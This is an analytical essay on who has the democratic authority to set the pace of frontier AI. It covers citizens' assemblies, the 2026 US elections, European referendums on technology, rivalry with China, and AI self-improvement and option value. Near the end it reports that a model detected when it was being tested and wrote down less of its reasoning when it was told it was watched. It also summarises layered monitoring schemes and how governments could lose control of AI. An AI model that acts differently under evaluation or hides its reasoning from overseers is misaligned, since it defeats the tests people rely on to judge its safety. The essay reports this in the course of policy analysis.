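An assembly might still be useful in a prisoner's dilemma if it persuaded voters or officials that the danger was real, because that could change how much they value a lead. Persuading them is slower and less certain than reassuring players who already want to cooperate.

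### What a witness could check

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, think that limits on frontier AI development can be verified and independently audited. But Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, told Liron Shapira in the interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt with confidence doesn't exist yet.

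Both could be right, because an auditor with legal access to an American company can read its logs and interview its staff, while an outsider trying to confirm that China isn't training a model in secret has much less evidence. Pace should at least be easier to check than safety, since a large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, whereas nobody has a reliable test for whether the finished model will behave safely.

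One hundred people chosen by lot would have to rely on technical staff to inspect a data centre. They would contribute by choosing those staff, questioning them and reporting honestly what they found. They have no shares in an AI company and no election to win, which gives them an advantage over most other witnesses.

Governments might still not believe them. A group of 100 that matched the world's population would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and 4 Americans. The US government would probably dislike those numbers, and could also doubt that a member living in Shanghai is free to criticise Chinese companies. The Chinese government might distrust organisers funded by Western foundations. The translator in Nairobi couldn't count on a fellow Kenyan being included, since a purely random group of 100 would have about an even chance of containing none. With 1,000 members, that chance would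 be about one in a thousand.

### Who picks the experts

Assembly members learn most of what they know about AI from the people the organisers invite, so whoever picks those people has great influence. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes an American council of 100 representative members who would serve for two years and choose between constitutions, the documents that set out how an AI model should behave. They would start with three months of training. Experts in government and industry would compile the materials, and a federal agency would help to vet them. The training is thorough, but it lets companies help write the materials for the people who are meant to judge their work.

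Michigan's redistricting commission shows the risk of depending on advisers. Its members are 13 citizens whom the state picks at random from applicants, and it drew the state's election districts in 2021. According to Equality by Lot's *Bagenstos on sortition in the Michigan Independent Citizens Redistricting Commission*, the law professor Sam Bagenstos uses the commission to examine what he calls a persistent objection to lotteries, that the people chosen lack the expertise for complex questions. In 2023 federal judges threw out 13 of the commission's districts in and around Detroit because the commissioners, following their experts' advice, had relied too heavily on race in drawing them.

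Cambridge handled this better by making scientists with opposing views question each other in front of the board. An AI assembly could go further by letting developers, their critics and independent scientists each name some of the witnesses, requiring every witness to declare who pays them, and letting members call others with the assembly's own money. This wouldn't remove bias, but members who heard experts contradict each other would at least know that the question is open.

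### Who would obey

Assemblies have had the most effect where a government committed to responding. The Irish assembly's recommendations on abortion led to a 2018 referendum that changed the constitution. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of the 2019–20 climate convention "without filter", then immediately rejected three and weakened others. The convention still influenced a major climate law, but many of its 150 members felt let down.

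No government has authority over every frontier developer, so a worldwide assembly would have even less power than the French one. Landemore doesn't expect its rules to be legally binding. She compares them with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners have cited for decades, though she admits that many countries violate it daily. She suggests that countries that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on chips. This might worry a small country, but it is a weak threat against the United States or China, which control much of what would be withheld.

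She would like the United Nations to convene the final assembly. The UN has the widest membership, but its members have so far given it little to enforce. Goldberg reports in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that the UN's special summit on AI safety aimed to find practical ways of working together rather than to negotiate formal rules.

Citizens' assemblies would probably have the best chance of influencing policy if a group of governments promised in advance to respond to their recommendations. If Congress were considering a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, for instance, it could ask an American assembly to recommend the length and promise the assembly a vote in Congress on its recommendation. This would give the public's judgement real influence in one country, but the translator in Nairobi would still have no say.

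### Is it fast enough?

The Cambridge board took about five months and the French convention nine, so an assembly that had to approve each new model would always be late. A permanent body would at least save the time spent recruiting people. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes one that Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others backed at its launch in September 2024. Its organisers, who include Patel and Wilson, planned to start discussing AI in early 2026. A related campaign, Citizens' Track on AI, was still designing local assemblies on AI that September.

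In her August essay, Landemore tries to solve the problem of speed with three processes that run at different speeds. Chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and produce a draft within months. People would then test and correct the draft in online discussions. If there were time, national assemblies, and finally a global one, could ratify or replace the result.

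The chatbot stage is fast, but it has the weaknesses that an assembly is supposed to avoid. It would reach people who use AI and miss many who avoid it or have no internet. The companies whose pace is in question would run the interviews, using systems that can out-persuade champion debaters. Landemore accepts that the models aren't neutral, and cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found their apparent values were often more extreme than those of the average person in the countries it compared. She replies that early democratic constitutions also excluded most people, and that later generations corrected them. But women in many countries waited more than a century to be included, and there might not be time to correct a mistake about superintelligence.

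So a quick consultation should count only as input. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, is more hopeful about the stage in between. It argues that AI tools that summarise discussion let assemblies grow to tens of thousands of people while members still talk in small groups. This would help with representation, provided that members can check whether the summary matches what they said.

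### What an assembly should not decide

Some decisions don't suit a citizens' assembly, however fast it works. If a swarm of AI agents is attacking hospitals, engineers have to find the cause and officials have to act within hours. An assembly could limit in advance what officials may do in such an emergency, for example by setting how long they may shut down a model before a court reviews the order. It could later judge whether officials kept to those limits.

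A citizens' assembly shouldn't vote on how likely a disaster is, for the same reason that the Cambridge board didn't vote on whether a microbe could survive outside the laboratory. Its members also shouldn't need to see secrets that would be dangerous if they leaked, such as how a company protects its model weights or how a model could help someone make a weapon. They can ask cleared specialists whether a safeguard works without learning how to defeat it.

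A majority of a citizens' assembly, like a majority of voters, can't consent to a serious danger on behalf of someone who refuses it. The assembly can only recommend what level of risk would be justified. Assemblies are best suited to questions where experts have narrowed down the facts but people still have to choose, such as how long a new model should wait before it helps build the next one, and how much evidence of safety should be enough to end the wait.

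## Whether an elected government has the last word

A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI would advise a government that voters have already elected. That government can order companies to wait, fine the ones that don't, and change its mind later. An opponent of a slowdown might say that the public has therefore decided already:

1. In a democracy, the public decides what the law should be by electing a government.
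2. The elected government of the United States has refused to slow AI down.
3. So the public has decided that AI shouldn't slow down, whatever people tell pollsters.

In the autumn of 2026, the second premise was true of the president but less clearly true of Congress. The conclusion wouldn't follow even if both had refused.

### The president's refusal and the accord

Two days after Amodei's first essay, President Trump asked on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He called the claim that AI will take over the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). At the end of September, he promised never to "stifle the growth of a technology that will be bigger than the industrial revolution," as Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech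 executives* reports.

President Trump has some claim to a mandate for revoking President Biden's executive order on AI, which made developers of the most powerful models share safety test results with the government. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding" and compared to a constitution. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains its four layers of control:

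1. The company monitors what its models can do, during training and afterwards, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary. The government doesn't appoint the auditors or choose the tests, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company may train its next model. The text mentions possible future laws, and Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

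The Trump administration refused to regulate AI and left the pace to the companies. It didn't order them to go fast, so a developer that races can't say that the voters told it to. David Sacks, who shaped much of the administration's AI policy, wrote that he would support companies that slowed down because their unreleased models scared them. "But stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," he added, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

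### Congress before and after the vote

Congress had done little by the time of the election. In July the House Science Committee approved eleven bills from a bipartisan package on AI, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers of the largest models publish information about them, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside reviews. According to WLRN, it would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan, called the legislative process "frustratingly slow".

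On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that from January they will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Since the election, members of Congress have mostly been preparing. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte, and her new version would require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build its successors. A month after the election, according to the Associated Press, lawmakers still hadn't agreed on what a final bill should contain, including whether federal rules should override state ones.

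Even a united Democratic party couldn't pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so if every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

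Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a strong law on frontier AI early in 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it. But National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle.

From January, the country will have a president who opposes a slowdown and a Congress in which many members want one. Both were elected, so both can claim to represent the voters. The Constitution determines which bills become law, but not which election better reflected what people think about the pace of AI.

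### Was it an election about AI?

The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* puts the figure at 65% among Democrats and 39% among Republicans. Lau and colleagues conclude that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy". Hashim disagrees and thinks AI didn't decide most people's votes.

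The exit poll is weak evidence that it did, because a voter can call several issues major factors. A poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centres, but less concern about them than about the cost of living, immigration and the economy. The NBC question also combined AI and data centres, and people can dislike a noisy data centre nearby without having a view on how fast companies should train models.

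Local ballots came closest to a direct vote. Voters in ten states decided on 41 measures to restrict data centres and passed 40. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions against reading these results as one national verdict, because the measures ranged from outright bans to zoning rules and more than half were in Ohio.

People's reasons were mostly local too. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When asked to explain why in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after the researchers controlled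 for party, ideology and background. This suggests that the issue helped Democrats, although some people may have turned against data centres because candidates they already liked opposed them.

These local votes might still slow AI more than anything Congress has done. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned US data centre expansion. A town has the right to decide what gets built on its land, but its residents were voting about water and noise, and probably few of them meant to set the pace of frontier AI.

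### Campaign money from AI companies and their investors

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Super PACs are funds that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The table draws on NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and, for the donors, on Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

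| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Donors include | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised before the election |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

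Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but many of them were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Heavy spending also failed to win some of the most expensive contests. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a primary there in which Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million to support Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race.

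AI money may have affected the choice of candidates, even though it didn't decide the result in November. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, published days before the election, which found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Far fewer people vote in primaries, and a candidate who loses one isn't on the ballot in November. Companies and investors with a stake in the pace of AI paid for much of the campaigning on both sides, which is a reason to be careful with either side's claim to a mandate.

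### How a party can win while losing on every issue

Even an election free of big donors can misrepresent what voters want, because each voter has one vote for a whole list of policies. The Russian political thinker Moisei Ostrogorski complained about this in 1902 and wanted to replace permanent parties with temporary leagues that each campaigned on a single issue. Political scientists later named a paradox after him.

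Suppose five people choose between two parties that disagree about AI, taxes and health care. Party L wants fast AI, and party R wants slow AI. Each person cares equally about the three issues and votes for the party they agree with on more of them.

| Voter | AI | Taxes | Health care | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | R | L | L | L |
| Ben | L | R | L | L |
| Carla | L | L | R | L |
| Dev | R | R | R | R |
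| Ella | R | R | R | R |
| Majority | R, 3 to 2 | R, 3 to 2 | R, 3 to 2 | L, 3 to 2 |

Party L wins the election by 3 votes to 2. Its leader announces that the people have chosen fast AI, although three of the five voters want slow AI, and most of them also disagree with L on taxes and health care.

The example shows that the first premise of the argument for a mandate is too strong, though it is invented and doesn't show how often this happens. L's victory entitles it to govern, but it isn't good evidence of what voters think about any one of its policies.

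If Ann cared more about AI than about taxes and health care together, she would vote for R, and R would win. An election is therefore better evidence about an issue when many people vote on that issue alone, as the NBC poll might suggest some did in 2026. But many other voters were like Ann. Most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area and mostly voted Republican anyway, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

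The paradox is as much a problem for the Democrats as for Trump. Some people who voted for them in November presumably wanted cheaper groceries and had no objection to fast AI. Because pollsters asked people about the pace of AI, their polls are better evidence than either election that most Americans want it to slow down.

### Why not just follow the polls?

If polls measure opinion on AI better than elections do, it might seem that Congress should just follow the polls. Edmund Burke gave the classic reply in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a member of parliament owed them his judgement as well as his hard work, and betrayed them if he gave it up for their opinion. (Six years later he withdrew from the contest for his seat because he was about to lose it.)

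Representatives have to make consistent choices. Most of the people who told CBS News in September that they wanted AI to slow down also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. A pollster can record both wishes, but a legislator who writes a bill has to decide how long companies must wait, who enforces the rule and what happens if China doesn't wait. It is better for a committee to make that trade-off openly than for a pollster to make it through the wording of a survey.

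Voters can also hold representatives responsible. If Congress imposed a 90-day wait that turned out to be a serious mistake, voters could look up who had supported it and vote against them. They can't vote out the 64% of respondents who said "too fast". But elections bundle many issues together, which weakens this advantage, because a voter who disagrees with her senator only about AI will probably still vote for the senator.

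The last argument concerns minorities. In a poll, a patient who needs a new treatment counts for no more than someone who mildly dislikes chatbots. She can testify at a congressional hearing, however, and a senator from her state may bargain for an exception. Courts can protect her rights even when a majority would ignore them. But an AI company is also a minority with a lot at stake, and it can afford far more lobbyists than she can.

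These are good reasons to let elected representatives make the final decision, even when they vote against the polls. But public opinion should still have weight, so a senator who votes against a slowdown owes her constituents a reason beyond having won an election.

### Himmelreich's case against democratizing AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich goes further in defending existing institutions. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argues against calls to involve more people, more directly, in more decisions about AI. He makes five objections:

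1. Such calls rest on weak grounds, because they don't answer a real demand to make some exercise of power legitimate.
2. More participation would duplicate work that existing institutions already do.
3. Participation takes time and money, which leads to injustice.
4. The public has moral blind spots of its own, so participation would create new moral problems.
5. Participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that people complain about.

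He would rather make the agencies and officials who carry out collective decisions more democratic.

His objections are strongest for everyday uses of AI. If a bank's software unfairly refuses loans to Black applicants, they need a court that enforces the law against discrimination. A public meeting about the software would take up their evenings, and the majority might not care.

The pace of frontier AI is a harder case for Himmelreich. People who complain about it mostly object that a few executives are exposing them to danger without any authority to do so, which is a demand for legitimacy. A say in the decision is a fitting remedy for that complaint, but it wouldn't be for biased software. The second objection also depends on whether existing institutions do their job. Congress has the power to set a pace but had not used it by early December. Himmelreich could fairly answer that a legislature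 isn't broken just because it hasn't acted yet, and that the new Congress deserves a chance. That answer will become less convincing if Congress doesn't act in 2027 either.

His point about the burden of participation depends on the form it takes. If 150 million Americans each studied a national question about AI for an hour, that would take 150 million hours. An assembly of 150 people meeting for eight full days would take about 10,000 hours, and the organisers could pay the members. Choosing the members by lottery also avoids part of the injustice he worries about, since meetings open to everyone tend to attract people with free time and strong opinions.

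His positive proposal suits the pace question well. A 1946 law requires most federal agencies to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and respond to the important ones before the rule takes effect. If Congress gave an agency the power to set a waiting period, the public would have a legal right to comment, and people harmed by the rule could ask a court to check whether the agency had considered their objections. But the companies would probably send the longest and best-informed comments, so the agency might also commission an assembly or a survey.

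### Three referendums on technology

A referendum avoids bundling by asking about one issue at a time. The US Constitution doesn't provide for national referendums and the country has never held one, but three European countries have let voters decide on a disputed technology.

Austria had finished building its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, when the government asked voters in November 1978 whether to switch it on. They voted no by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month and put the ban in the constitution in 1999, and the plant has never run.

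Even this vote was partly about Chancellor Bruno Kreisky. He had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some of his opponents probably voted against the nuclear plant to get rid of him. He stayed, and six months later his party won the general election with 51% of the vote. If that win had been a mandate for all his policies, it would have included the plant that voters had just rejected.

In March 1980 Swedish voters chose between three options. All of them would eventually end nuclear power.

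- *Lines 1 and 2* allowed up to twelve reactors and a gradual phase-out that depended on jobs and welfare. Line 2 added public ownership and energy saving. They got 19% and 39%.
- *Line 3* would have closed the six reactors already running within ten years. It got 39%.

The referendum was only advisory, and it gave people who wanted to keep nuclear power for good no option to vote for. Parliament then set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor, but it dropped the deadline in 1997 and voted in 2010 to allow new reactors. The referendum set the direction of policy for about thirty years, but the promised closure never happened, and six reactors still run today.

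In November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops by 56% to 44%, though scientists could continue their research. Parliament has extended the ban each time it was due to expire, so it has now lasted 21 years. Its supporters see it as a cautious policy that still works, while its critics could fairly say that voters agreed to only five years.

| Vote | What it settled | How long it has lasted |
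|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1978 | One finished plant would not open | 48 years, after parliament made it law |
| Sweden, 1980 | A gradual phase-out | About 30 years on paper, never completed |
| Switzerland, 2005 | A five-year pause in farming, not research | 21 years, through extensions by parliament |

In each country the result lasted as long as parliament wanted it to. The size of the majority mattered much less, since the narrowest vote has lasted longest. Voters also did best with a concrete question, such as whether to run a power station. "Slower AI" could mean a dozen different rules, so whoever drafted the options would have as much influence as the people who drafted the three on Sweden's ballot.

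The Swiss vote is the closest model for AI because it limited one use of a technology for a fixed time and did not restrict research. In an AI version, voters might decide whether companies should wait 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, with the rule expiring after two years unless Congress renewed it. Even a ban that needs renewal can outlast its purpose, as critics of the Swiss ban would say, so the law might also require a public review of the evidence before each extension.

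### If America slows down, will China take the lead?

Many officials who accept that the public wants a slowdown would still refuse one because of China. According to Mint, Trump says the AI race will have a winner and a loser, with no "second place". Someone can accept this objection's factual premise, that American restraint would hand the lead to China, and still reject its moral premise, that the United States should therefore keep going at full speed.

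Whether the factual premise is true depends on the size of the lead and the length of the delay. Suppose the United States is 8 months ahead and slows down for 6 months while Chinese companies carry on. If they make progress entirely on their own, the lead shrinks to 2 months. But Chinese developers also learn from American models and published research. If half of their progress depends on these sources, they will slow down too, and the lead will shrink only to 5 months. These numbers are invented, and a real delay could preserve the lead or lose it. But Trump has said that the United States is "leading by a lot". If he is right, it can delay for several months and stay ahead.

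The government can also protect a lead by restricting China's access to chips, and it can't claim that speed is its only choice until it has fully tried those controls. The administration has been less strict about chips than its talk of a race suggests. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell a powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had been shipped. Nvidia has since stopped its H200 shipments to China. Members of both parties now want tighter controls.

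The moral premise needs a comparison of dangers. Suppose the chance of a worldwide disaster is 5% if the United States races and stays ahead, 3% if it slows down and stays ahead, and 10% if it slows down and a less careful Chinese developer overtakes it. Let *q* be the chance that slowing down loses the lead. Slowing down is then safer when

3 × (1 − *q*) + 10 × *q* < 5

which means when *q* is below 2/7, or about 29%. Officials who think a delay would probably lose the lead have a reason to race, but only if they also have good grounds for thinking that Chinese developers are much more dangerous. If a Chinese lead carried the same 3% risk as a careful American one, slowing down would be safer whatever happened to the lead.

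American officials may reply that they fear Chinese power as well as accidents. They could reasonably worry about an authoritarian government having the best cyberweapons, and a democracy may accept some risk to protect its own freedom. But this is a stronger reason for Americans to accept a risk themselves than to impose it on the translator in Nairobi, who may not care much whether an American or a Chinese company owns the most capable model.

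The philosopher Bernard Williams raised a moral doubt in 1973 about the argument that somebody worse will do it anyway. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job at a laboratory that develops them. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Williams denied that George must obviously accept. His doubt is less persuasive if the danger is extinction, because most people would probably care more about preventing that than about avoiding complicity. But George knows that the other chemist will take the job, whereas Trump can't be that sure China would go ahead anyway until he has seriously tried to get an agreement. He told reporters in September that he "didn't want to do anything" with China because the United States was ahead, although the two governments had just agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents.

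### What a majority may decide for other countries

A national majority has the most authority over costs that fall on its own country. If Americans vote for a slower pace and lose some economic growth, they have made a choice about their own lives, and the losing side can campaign to reverse it. If they vote for a faster pace that could kill people in Kenya, Kenyans have not authorized the US government to take that risk.

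This makes it easier for a national vote to justify slowing down than speeding up, but a slowdown affects foreigners too. It may delay medicines they would have used, and if it did hand the lead to a careless developer, it could put them in more danger. The rivalry objection is most convincing as a point about everyone's safety, because a claim that Americans are entitled to win gives the rest of the world no reason to accept the risk.

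A country can still negotiate when a neighbour makes a decision its voters oppose, as Austria did over nuclear power. Austrian voters had rejected nuclear power, but in 2000 the Czech Republic opened a large nuclear plant at Temelín, near the Austrian border. Austrians had no vote on the plant, but their government got the Czech government to agree to share information and review the plant's safety. Many Austrians wanted more, but the agreement gave them some protection that an Austrian vote could not have provided.

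### Who could speak for the public in China and the EU

An agreement on pace would need partners who can speak for their own people. Voters in the European Union are represented by the European Parliament, which they elect directly, and by the Council, where ministers from their elected national governments sit. Both bodies had to approve the EU's AI Act, which the Parliament passed in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The law requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it sets no limit on pace.

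A German who wants slower AI can therefore vote for it in theory, but European elections are mostly fought over national politics, so bundling is at least as bad as in the United States. A petition signed by a million Europeans obliges the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to respond but not to act. Since most frontier developers are elsewhere, the EU can mainly set conditions for selling models in Europe, and it can't order a company in California to train more slowly.

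The Chinese government claims to speak for its people through the Communist Party and the National People's Congress, a legislature of nearly 3,000 deputies. Citizens elect deputies directly only at the lowest levels. Those deputies choose the next level up, and so on to the national congress. The party controls the nominations. Nobody can vote the party out or lead a national campaign against its AI policy.

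Chinese officials don't necessarily ignore public opinion. In 2023 they published draft rules on generative AI, invited comments for a month and then softened several of the strictest requirements. Chinese citizens could comment and may have influenced the rules, but they had no way to make officials consult them or act on their views. Surveys offer limited evidence of what the public wants. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey found strong support in China for regulating AI, though people there may be careful about what they tell a pollster.

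A treaty between the United States and China could still protect Chinese citizens, who have an interest in avoiding a disaster even if they didn't choose the officials who sign the treaty. But neither government could claim that the Chinese public had agreed to a particular pace of AI development. An election result alone would not let the American president claim that the American public had agreed to it either. He would need more evidence, such as a vote in Congress after open hearings on that pace.

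## Self-improvement and decisions that cannot be taken back

Voters can tolerate a government's mistakes because they can replace the government. If Congress made companies wait 60 days before using a new model to build its successor, and 60 days turned out to be too short, a later Congress could change it to 90. People can also leave many decisions to companies because legislators can still pass a law if things go badly.

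Self-improvement may not allow a second attempt. That is the basis of an argument for controlling it more strictly than ordinary training:

1. A public may leave a decision to others only while it can still reverse it.
2. Self-improvement may end that ability, because AI advances faster than people can deliberate or because control passes to someone they can't overrule.
3. So developers need the public's permission before they go ahead.

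The first premise is too broad. A farmer who cuts down an old oak can't put it back, but few people think he needs a referendum first. His neighbours can still pass a law to protect the other oaks. The premise is more plausible if it covers only decisions that take away people's power to make later ones, and only when a great deal depends on that power.

The second premise is partly about speed. The French climate convention took nine months. If AI research went at twice its old speed, it would make eighteen months' worth of progress in that time. At ten times the old speed, it would make seven and a half years' worth, and the members would be voting on models that nobody used any more. Control could also pass to the company whose systems improve fastest, to a foreign government, or to the AI systems themselves.

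### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Governments that see no need to restrain frontier AI today may change their minds, and in *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether they would still be able to restrain it then. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, so he is more worried than most. But his question matters even to people who oppose any restriction now.

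He starts with a plan in which governments would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing, gather most AI chips in data centres they can monitor, and let rival countries check compliance. He then lists fifteen developments that could defeat the plan and judges how hard each would be to undo. Six of them are in this table.

| Development | How it weakens control | Can governments undo it? |
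|---|---|---|
| Chips spread to places governments can't track | Someone could train a model in secret | With difficulty |
| Better methods reduce the computing that training needs | Dangerous models fall below the legal limit | Almost impossible |
| A developer trains a dangerous model | Copies may survive any order to delete it | Almost impossible |
| The economy comes to depend on AI | Limits become costly and unpopular | With difficulty |
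| AI companies gain political influence | They lobby against limits | Yes |
| Rival countries refuse inspections | Nobody can trust an agreement | Yes |

It is much easier to stop people from training a dangerous model than to stop them from using one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even if a company deleted every copy of a dangerous model, it couldn't prove this to a rival government. Barnett concludes that governments have to act before anyone trains such a model.

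Better training methods are a slower problem for inspectors. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 in three years at the low estimate. At the high estimate, it would take less than one chip, and inspectors could not watch every machine able to train it.

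Most of these developments could happen without self-improvement, so it differs from ordinary training partly in degree. Self-improvement would bring better methods sooner and weaken a check that governments could use now. Fairly few researchers can advance the frontier, so officials could interview them about their work and might notice if many of them joined a secret programme. Officials couldn't monitor thousands of copies of a model this way.

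Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a dangerous successor, and he wants governments to prevent such models from being trained. This is stricter than Amodei's speed limit on self-improvement, which applies once the model exists. Barnett's rule would be hard to apply because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before training it.

Barnett admits this, and says that no clear sign marks the point of no return for any of the fifteen developments, so he infers that governments should act early. A critic could reply that the same ignorance would have justified acting at any time in the past ten years. But Barnett recommends only modest steps. He wants governments to track chips, develop ways to monitor them, make companies report what their models can do, and talk to China. None of these steps stops anyone from training a model, so his case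 for them doesn't depend on knowing when the danger will arrive.

### What waiting is worth

Economists can calculate the value of keeping a decision open. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how in 1974 for decisions about developing wild land, which people can build on later but can't easily restore. Suppose that letting AI improve itself has a 0.8 chance of gaining 100 and a 0.2 chance of losing 200, and that waiting would reveal which will happen.

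- *Going ahead now* is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40.
- *Waiting* is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80, minus the cost of the wait, because people would go ahead only if the news was good.

Waiting is better if the losses from delay are less than 40, even though going ahead now is a good bet. The extra 40 is the option value of waiting.

The result depends on the loss being permanent. Suppose people could stop a failing project after losing only 20. Going ahead now would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76, and waiting would be better only if the delay caused a loss of less than 4. This is a good reason to treat self-improvement more strictly than a model whose faults a company can find and fix after release.

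The harms of waiting include the deaths that earlier AI might have prevented. But people would still have today's models. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez thinks these models could transform science and medicine by themselves.

### When learning requires building

The example assumes that waiting reveals whether the system is dangerous. Suppose instead that a year of testing would catch a dangerous system only half the time. The probability of mistakenly going ahead with a dangerous system would then be 0.1, and waiting would be worth 80 − 0.1 × 200 = 60. Waiting would be better than going ahead now only if the delay reduced that value by less than 20. If testing caught nothing, waiting would gain nothing.

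Tests of current models may miss a lot. Rodriguez says that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, detected about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading it.

People may be able to learn some facts about self-improvement only by trying it. Amodei gave a similar reason for not pausing in 2023. If the only way to learn whether self-improvement is safe is to let it run, waiting delays the risk without reducing it.

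Developers might be able to learn in small steps, by letting a model do a limited part of the research, having people check the results, and waiting 60 to 90 days before giving the next model a larger part. They would get most of the information while they could still stop. This works only if no step is too large to reverse, and Barnett's warning applies here, because a company might not recognise such a step until it had taken it. That is a reason to have outsiders review the evidence between steps, but not to refuse to take any steps at all.

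### A pause that nobody ends

A pause may also be hard to reverse. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that now may be the best chance to build it. The essay attributes AI progress to Moore's law, the long-run tendency of chips to become more powerful for the same price, and to rapid growth in investment, which depends on market sentiment. wolajacy expects that if a pause frightened investors, their money would be very hard to bring back.

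The earlier example can account for this worry. Let *r* be the chance that development restarts after a pause if the news is good. If waiting has no other downside and reveals the truth, it is worth 80*r*, which exceeds 40 only when *r* is above one-half. If the tests catch only half of the dangerous cases, waiting is worth 60*r*, and *r* must be above two-thirds. So anyone who proposes a pause should be able to explain how it would end.

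Some pauses have lasted, and others have ended quickly. The Swiss ban on genetically modified crops has long outlasted its original five years, whereas Cambridge let its DNA research go ahead within months, probably partly because it had a board whose job was to recommend what should happen next. The companies' own pauses in 2026 were mostly short.

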